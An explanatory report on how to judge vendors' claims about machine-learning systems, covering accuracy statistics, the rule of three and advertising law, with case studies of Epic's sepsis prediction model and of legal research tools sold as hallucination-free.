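# Vendor Assurances About Machine-Learning Systems and the Failures That Followed

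## What a vendor's assurance claims and what would warrant it

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from patterns in data. Companies sell or run them to read medical scans, price houses, drive cars and answer questions. Most people who rely on such a system cannot test it, so they depend on what the company says about it. An assurance is a public statement by a developer or operator that its system performs to some standard or is safe to rely on.

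A product can perform worse than its vendor claimed on one measure and better on another. The maker of a program that detects blood clots in the lungs told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, that it caught 89.7% of clots on scans ordered for some other reason. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) reports that the program caught 73.5% in ordinary use. It also raised far fewer false alarms than the maker had reported, about one for every 500 clot-free scans, whereas the FDA figures implied one in ten.

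The clot program's maker gave an accuracy figure. Other assurances compare the system with something else ("safer than a human"), deny that some failure occurs ("never", "free of"), describe a process ("extensively tested") or announce a repair ("we have fixed it"). Each kind of assurance needs different evidence, and a company may have plenty for one and none for another.

### What an accuracy figure means

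Suppose a hospital runs an alarm for some illness on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have it. The numbers here are invented.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of examined patients who have the illness, is 5%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. A nurse who hears the alarm needs the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%. The vendor could also advertise that the system is correct for 89.5% of patients, which is true but nearly useless, since an alarm that never sounded would be correct for 95%.

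Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In a ward where 1% of patients are ill, the same alarm gives 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of 7.5%. With the software unchanged, the value is 67% in a ward where 20% are ill.

Most such systems compute a risk score and sound the alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms, so a vendor can usually raise sensitivity by accepting lower specificity, or the reverse. The AUC (area under the curve, named for the graph of this trade-off) doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives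 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one ill and one well patient. If "alarm" and "no alarm" are the only scores, the ill patient ranks higher in 40 × 855 = 34,200 pairs and ties in 12,350, so the AUC is 0.85. Because this calculation doesn't depend on the base rate, the AUC is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many alarms will be false.

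All these numbers can get worse when a model is used on data from a new source. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a finished diabetes model on data from a separate health survey. The AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717, a loss of about a tenth, which is ordinary for clinical prediction models according to the reviews the paper cites. The reported positive predictive value fell from 43.8% to 22.3%, which the paper attributes partly to a lower base rate (13.3% against 18.5%) and partly to differences in the people and in how the data recorded diabetes. The 43.8% is somewhat inconsistent with the paper's own sensitivity, specificity and base rate, which imply about 36% for the original data, but the decline is still clear enough.

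An accuracy figure needs external validation, which means a test of the finished model, preferably by people other than its maker, on data from places or times that played no part in building it. The figure should also come with the threshold, the base rate and the kind of people in the test. Buyers often get neither. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* cites a 2025 review which found that only 5% of FDA-cleared AI devices for radiology had undergone prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of looking back at old records. Nearly half of the FDA's decision summaries omitted the study design or the sample size.

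### Comparisons, absences, processes and repairs

A comparison needs two failure rates with the same denominator, such as miles, views, users or queries, measured under similar conditions. A car that drives itself only on dry motorways may crash less per mile than the average motorist without being any better at driving. The comparison can also be biased against the car if its sensors log every scrape while the human figures come from police reports, which omit most scrapes.

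Claims of absence are harder. No number of trials can show that something never happens; trials can only put a ceiling on how often it does. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this result, known as the rule of three, the true failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such trials, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of "fewer than one in 10,000", a vendor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

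Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The rule assumes that any failure would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If a vendor's checks catch only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and a thousand near-identical queries are not. A vendor who says "never" therefore needs grounds other than trials, such as a fact about the design. For example, software with no network connection cannot send a customer's records over the internet.

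"Extensively tested" is the easiest assurance to make true, because a company can say it after running many tests even if the results were poor. The evidence for it is a record of what the company tried, how often, on which version, and with what outcome. The outcomes matter most to a listener who takes "tested" to mean "passed".

To support a claim that a fault has been fixed, the vendor has to reproduce the fault, show that it is gone, and rerun older tests to check that the change broke nothing else. This is slow when the fault is rare. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 uses, then even if the repair did nothing, 100 trials would show no failures about nine times in ten. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), researchers gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A database function from one version passed every test, then failed a security-related test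 the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change by Anthropic. But their trial was small and manual, and such models can answer the same request differently each time, so chance may explain the failure equally well. Either way, the first day's pass was weak evidence that the function was sound.

### What makes an assurance warranted

An assurance is warranted if, when giving it, the speaker had evidence to support the claim as worded, under the conditions in which people would rely on it. The idea goes back at least to *The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay in which the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that an old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of the doubt and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held the owner guilty however sincere he was, since the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship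 was safe. He thought the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though no one would have found out.

A later failure does not prove that an assurance was unwarranted. An alarm with a true sensitivity of 80% misses one case in five, so a missed patient is consistent with that claim. If a company says its system never fails, one failure proves the claim false, but the company may still have had good grounds for it at the time. Failures are still evidence about whether an assurance was warranted. Suppose a company promises at most one error in 1,000 uses, and customers meet three in the first 100. If the promise were true, this would happen by chance less than once in 6,000 such runs. Either the conditions of use differed from those of the tests, or the company ran too few tests to justify the promise.

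A run without failures doesn't prove that an assurance was warranted. The shipowner in Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief" trusted his ship because it had survived many voyages. He ignored the rule of three, by which n trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, and his ship's hull was getting older. A company that never tested its product and got lucky has no better grounds for its assurance than he had.

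The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a case about what companies tell investors, gives a sensible standard for how much contrary evidence a speaker can hold when stating an opinion. An opinion does not mislead merely because it turns out wrong, but a reasonable investor expects that it "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer may mislead investors. But if six senior lawyers approved the conduct and a single junior lawyer had doubts, the company need not mention those doubts, even if the junior lawyer was right.

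This test is hard for outsiders to apply because they rarely see the evidence the speaker had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI developers, notes that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When assessors do get more access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is published. As a result, the earlier evidence often becomes public only after a failure leads to an inquiry or lawsuit.

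### Why learning systems are hard to vouch for

An engineer who vouches for a payroll program can check it against a written specification of what it should do. A machine-learning system has no such specification. The developer collects examples and trains a model until its outputs fit them, and the evidence that the model works comes from held-out data, which are similar examples that the developer kept out of training.

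In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models with the same data and method, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which fixes the random starting point of training. The models did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. A stress test might compare results between groups of patients, use images from a different camera, or alter one detail that ought not to matter and check whether the answer changes. The researchers found this divergence in every field they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. A good held-out score therefore warrants little more than a claim about performance on more data of the same kind.

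The data a model receives in use often differ from its training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training images, but it would be missing wherever the model was supposed to help make the diagnosis. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish shifts caused by changes in the population from those caused by faults in the data feed. A vendor may be slow to learn the damage from either, because the true answers often arrive late or never, and vendors can't measure how far accuracy has fallen from a change in the inputs alone.

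An assurance can also go out of date because the product changes while the assurance's wording stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title phrase for changes that materially affect what users get but are not publicly disclosed. Even without altering the model itself, a company may rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a safety filter or send queries to a different model. Of the nine companies they examined that sell access to their own models, seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer was the one in the results. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times.

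### Puffery, substantiation and five questions

Some praise, known as puffery, is too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact, so it needs no evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which polices advertising, generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it refused to excuse "electronic miracle" as a description of a television aerial, because the phrase lent weight to other inflated claims in the same advertising. In a case against the online lender Upstart, which lawyers describe in Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025), a court accepted "fairly magical" as puffery but held that a "significant advantage" over models built on FICO credit scores was specific enough to sue over. Phrases like "we believe" also help a defendant. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*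 (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) discusses a ruling in which they helped the software company GitLab. "Extensively tested" is a borderline case, while "tested on 40,000 scans at six hospitals" is clearly a statement of fact.

An advertiser must have evidence, called substantiation, before making a factual claim. The FTC (1984) requires a "reasonable basis", and how much evidence that takes depends on factors such as the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field think reasonable. A company that advertises "tests prove" must have at least the tests it advertises. Evidence found afterwards does not meet the requirement. The agency says it will often decline to bring a case if the claim turned out to be true, whereas Clifford would still have faulted the company for making it without sufficient evidence.

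Whether the product is a hospital alarm or a driverless taxi, judging an assurance takes answers to five questions:

1. What exactly did the company say?
2. What evidence did it hold when it said so?
3. Who could check?
4. What did investigators, courts or researchers later document, as distinct from what a lawsuit alleges?
5. How did the company reply?

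## Epic's sepsis prediction model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the first signs, such as a racing heart or shortness of breath, also occur in many other illnesses. Hospitals therefore want software that identifies septic patients before the staff do.

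Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company, sells the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which computes a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient about every 15 minutes. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff see a warning. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

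The first version is a penalized logistic regression. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are entries in the patient's record and the b's are the weights. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said the model has 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and medication orders. Training finds the weights that best fit past patients, and the penalty discourages large weights so that the model doesn't fit coincidences in the data. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters that took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

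### What Epic told its customers

Epic's information sheet for customers listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, meaning that a patient with sepsis would score higher than a patient without it about four times in five. Epic told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that the accuracy figures and information about the model's training were on UserWeb, its customer website, and that hospital administrators could see the full formula. Epic also gave hospitals a tool for testing the model on their own patients. Customers with enough statisticians could therefore check the claim, but no one else could assess it until a customer published its results.

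*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) examined 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. One of the co-authors worked for Epic. The study counted a patient as septic if the hospital had recorded a diagnosis code for sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.73, a little below Epic's range but better than the 0.62 of the early-warning score the hospitals were already using. At a threshold of 5, 44% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. That share was high partly because sepsis was so common at these hospitals, at 18% of stays. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 7%, about 20% of the patients with an alert would have sepsis.

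### The Michigan study

In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and their colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the scores it had computed for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or had a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure that appeared within six hours of each other. Of these stays, 2,552 (7%) met this definition.

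The AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance can't explain why it falls outside Epic's range. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
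| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and did not flag 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without it, a specificity of 83%. Of the 6,971 stays with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis. The model did better than chance, since alerts on 6,971 stays chosen at random would have caught about 460 cases.

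Some press coverage misreported these results. MedCity News, in *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), treated the AUC of 0.63 as accuracy, reporting that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

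The researchers also examined how often an alert could have given doctors new information. Of the 843 septic patients with alerts, 660 had received timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped the remaining 183, who made up 7% of all sepsis cases. In total, the model issued alerts during 6,971 hospital stays, or 38 stays for each patient who might have benefited.

Staff who hear too many false alarms stop paying attention. MedCity News quotes a podcast interview in which Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, described a patient with a worsening lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heartbeat set off the sepsis warning two or three times a day. Habib said the nurses kept wondering whether they were failing the patient.

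### Why Epic and Michigan got different figures

In the University of Michigan's account of the study, Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

Epic and Wong differed first over which patients had sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals record to get paid and which vary between hospitals and even departments. According to Wong, the model had in effect learned "to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". Patients whose sepsis went unnoticed or unbilled counted as healthy in the training data, so the model learned to give similar patients low scores.

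Epic then dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore predicting when a clinician would recognize sepsis. If the clinician recognized it six hours late, Epic's data recorded the onset six hours late, and an alert five hours after the true onset would count as a success.

Third, many high scores came after treatment had begun. In a hypothetical case, a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood). Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so the score jumps at 12:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. The model is counted as 45 minutes early, although its score gave the doctor no new information.

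Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it. They measured its effect using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (often ordered when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers computed the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

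| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of those orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital could thus have an AUC above Epic's advertised range or one slightly worse than guessing. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs probably encode the clinician's suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally".

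Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. The record holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used data such as vital signs, nursing scores and age, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So a good part of the drop would have happened without leakage, though the AUC of Epic's model fell further.

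Epic's reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 may well have been accurate for sepsis defined by billing codes and dated from the start of treatment. But hospitals bought the alarm to warn them before anyone suspected sepsis, and the figure did not support an assurance that it would do so. Epic had some reason to know this by 2019, when Bennett and colleagues, including a co-author from Epic, reported that scores reached the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. They noted that the Colorado hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

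### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. It told Jercich that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. Michigan actually used that configuration, and its threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. The threshold does not affect the AUC, the figure on Epic's information sheet.

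The company also said that the study ignored the tuning a hospital must do before turning the model on. Since the first version had the same fixed weights everywhere, a hospital could tune only the alert threshold, who got the alerts and what those people did next. Such tuning can make the alerts far more useful, but it doesn't improve the model's ranking of patients, which is what the AUC measures.

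Epic's better argument was that the model improved on what it replaced. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of its clinicians wrote that the model found more septic patients with fewer alerts than SIRS, an older checklist of signs of inflammation that even a woman in labour can meet. The Colorado study, which Epic cited in its defence, supports a similar claim, because the model beat that health system's existing score. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients at Michigan whom staff might otherwise have missed. If staff were still reading the alerts, that is a real benefit for one health system in under a year.

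The evidence on whether the first version helped patients is mixed. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that septic emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, got antibiotics almost an hour sooner with the alarm and lived longer. Kamran and colleagues cite a different evaluation, by Burgin and others, that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

### Why accuracy varied between hospitals

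The Michigan results came from one health system, and a large university hospital treats unusually sick people. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the researchers suspected sepsis is hard to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems. They suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

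Accuracy measured at one hospital is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another, even when both run identical software. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, made this point and called for external validation before hospitals adopt such models widely. Conditions can also change within a hospital. According to Michigan Medicine, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

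### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own records. Three studies from 2026 have tested it.

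*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth, that had all retrained the model locally. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained version at Mass General Brigham for about six months, running it silently so the scores could not influence treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without retraining it at three hospitals around Boston. The table gives the three studies' results for Sepsis-3, with one score per stay.

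| | AUC | Sensitivity at the threshold used | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

This time the results supported Epic's own figure, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues cite an online meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that figure. The researchers also ran the old version in the background on the same patients. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version performed better at every site and every threshold.

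That side-by-side test is a fairer measure of the improvement than the difference between 0.63 and 0.92, because the 2021 study and the new ones covered different groups of patients. The 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the new ones include people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to distinguish from septic patients. Such visits made up 68% of the total at Mass General Brigham. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, compared with 0.89 overall.

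Label leakage seems to be a smaller problem in the new version. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site. The Massachusetts results are less reassuring, because the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when the researchers excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test, though it didn't fall when they excluded those recorded after orders for cultures or antibiotics.

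The favourable figures leave out some sepsis cases. Sepsis-3, as these researchers computed it, counts only patients who got both a culture and antibiotics, so it still misses cases that doctors never treated. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

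False alarms have also persisted. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for each true one when they counted one score per stay. But a nurse may see several alerts for the same patient during a stay. When the researchers checked each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the average AUC was 0.62. The two other teams also assessed individual scores and got AUCs of 0.75 or more for similar time windows. The lack of retraining may explain some of the difference, and so may Tuttle and colleagues' method of calculating accuracy separately for each hour of the stay. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alarm fatigue, cut their AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later true one.

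Hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new version, and that more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

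## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *AI on Trial*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, cites an earlier study in which general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions.

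LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated American legal research. Both offered lawyers AI tools that they said avoided hallucinations, mainly by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### How the tools produce an answer

A RAG system first searches a legal database for documents relevant to the lawyer's question. Many systems do this by converting texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then gives the question and the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. A model working alone may get the year of an obscure case wrong, but with RAG it can draw on the retrieved record.

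The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, found errors both in the search for sources and in the model's use of them. Sometimes the search returned the wrong material. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept. In another answer, it presented an outdated rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law, citing the case that had overturned it. The model can also misread a good source. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant company.

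### What the companies promised

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI for American customers on 25 October 2023 with a promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" (LexisNexis, 2023). Elsewhere in the same press release, the company claimed only that the tool "minimizes the risk of invented content". By 2024 LexisNexis was advertising citations that were "100% hallucination-free" and answers grounded in sources that lawyers could rely on "with confidence".

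Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because the company had restricted it to answering from reliable sources or not answering at all. Thomson Reuters launched its own tool, AI-Assisted Research, on Westlaw in November 2023. In the company's *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, a product director defines hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false, and adds, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

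The evidence that came with these claims mostly described how much work had gone into the products. LexisNexis mentioned more than 2,000 technologists and legal experts, and hundreds of thousands of answers that its experts had rated. Above the Law (2023) reported that Casetext had a "trust and reliability program" run by engineers and experienced lawyers. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Launches Generative AI-Powered Solutions for Research and Workflow* (2023) reported that over 1,400 customers had put more than 4,000 hours into testing and training CoCounsel. None of this evidence includes an error rate, so it could support a claim that the products were extensively tested but not a claim that they don't make things up.

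Thomson Reuters did have test results, but it described them only in June 2024. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, wrote for Thomson Reuters that the company had tried the tool on hundreds of real research questions before release. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled their disagreements. The company also knew that the tool made mistakes. Dahn (2024) reports in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the company asked lawyers before the launch whether they would rather wait for a perfect version, and most said they wanted the tool immediately. Since the launch, a notice on the tool's homepage has warned that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". The claim "We avoid that" is hard to reconcile with this notice unless hallucination means something much narrower than the product director's own definition.

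Customers could check individual answers, but measuring an error rate takes a lot of skilled labour. The law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing a product from another company, Harvey, without producing hard metrics. LexisNexis's terms of service also banned automated queries, so anyone testing Lexis+ AI had to paste in questions by hand.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues did exactly that. On 22 March 2024 they preregistered the study, which means that they lodged their plan and questions with an outside body before running the test. This kept them from choosing questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. There were 202 questions:

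- 80 on general legal research, including questions from practice bar exams
- 70 on matters that vary by place or time, such as recently overturned cases
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels

People with legal expertise graded every answer. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted it as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave correct information without citing a source. To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them.

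| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The researchers also tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model on which Westlaw's tool appears to have run, on the same questions without a legal database. It hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so RAG probably helped. But some of the products' advantage came from giving more incomplete answers. Excluding those answers, the hallucination rates calculated from the table are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI. On this measure, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

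With only 202 questions, luck affects these figures. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate is 0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83/202), or 12% to 22%. The same formula gives 27% to 39% for Westlaw, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Part of the difference comes from answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. If both products made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 17% would rise to 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%, at Westlaw's length. By this rough calculation, length accounts for about half the gap.

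The products also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search had found relevant documents. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Relying on trusted content, which is how Thomson Reuters had said it avoided hallucinations, does little to prevent a model from misreading that content.

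The confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty about how closely the test questions resemble the ones lawyers ask. The researchers deliberately made the test hard, and they say their rates are not estimates of how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. This is a serious limitation for a lawyer deciding how far to trust the next answer, but it matters much less for judging a claim like "does not make up facts", which has no exception for hard questions.

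### The dispute with Thomson Reuters

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's how-to guides, templates and articles about legal practice. The legal technology blog LawSites reported complaints that it was unfair to compare this tool with Lexis+ AI, which searches case law.

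The critics had a point. One of the researchers' examples was the question why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected the mistake. The researchers had also quoted Dahn's statement that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" without mentioning that he meant the Westlaw product, which they had not tested.

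Thomson Reuters complained that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for legal research and called Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "the right tool for this work". It then gave the researchers access to that tool, and they ran their questions on it in late May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reported that AI-Assisted Research gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

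Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) contrasted this with the researchers' figure of 42%. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because accuracy across the products was highest on the false-premise questions, the strangest in the set, and lower on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice.

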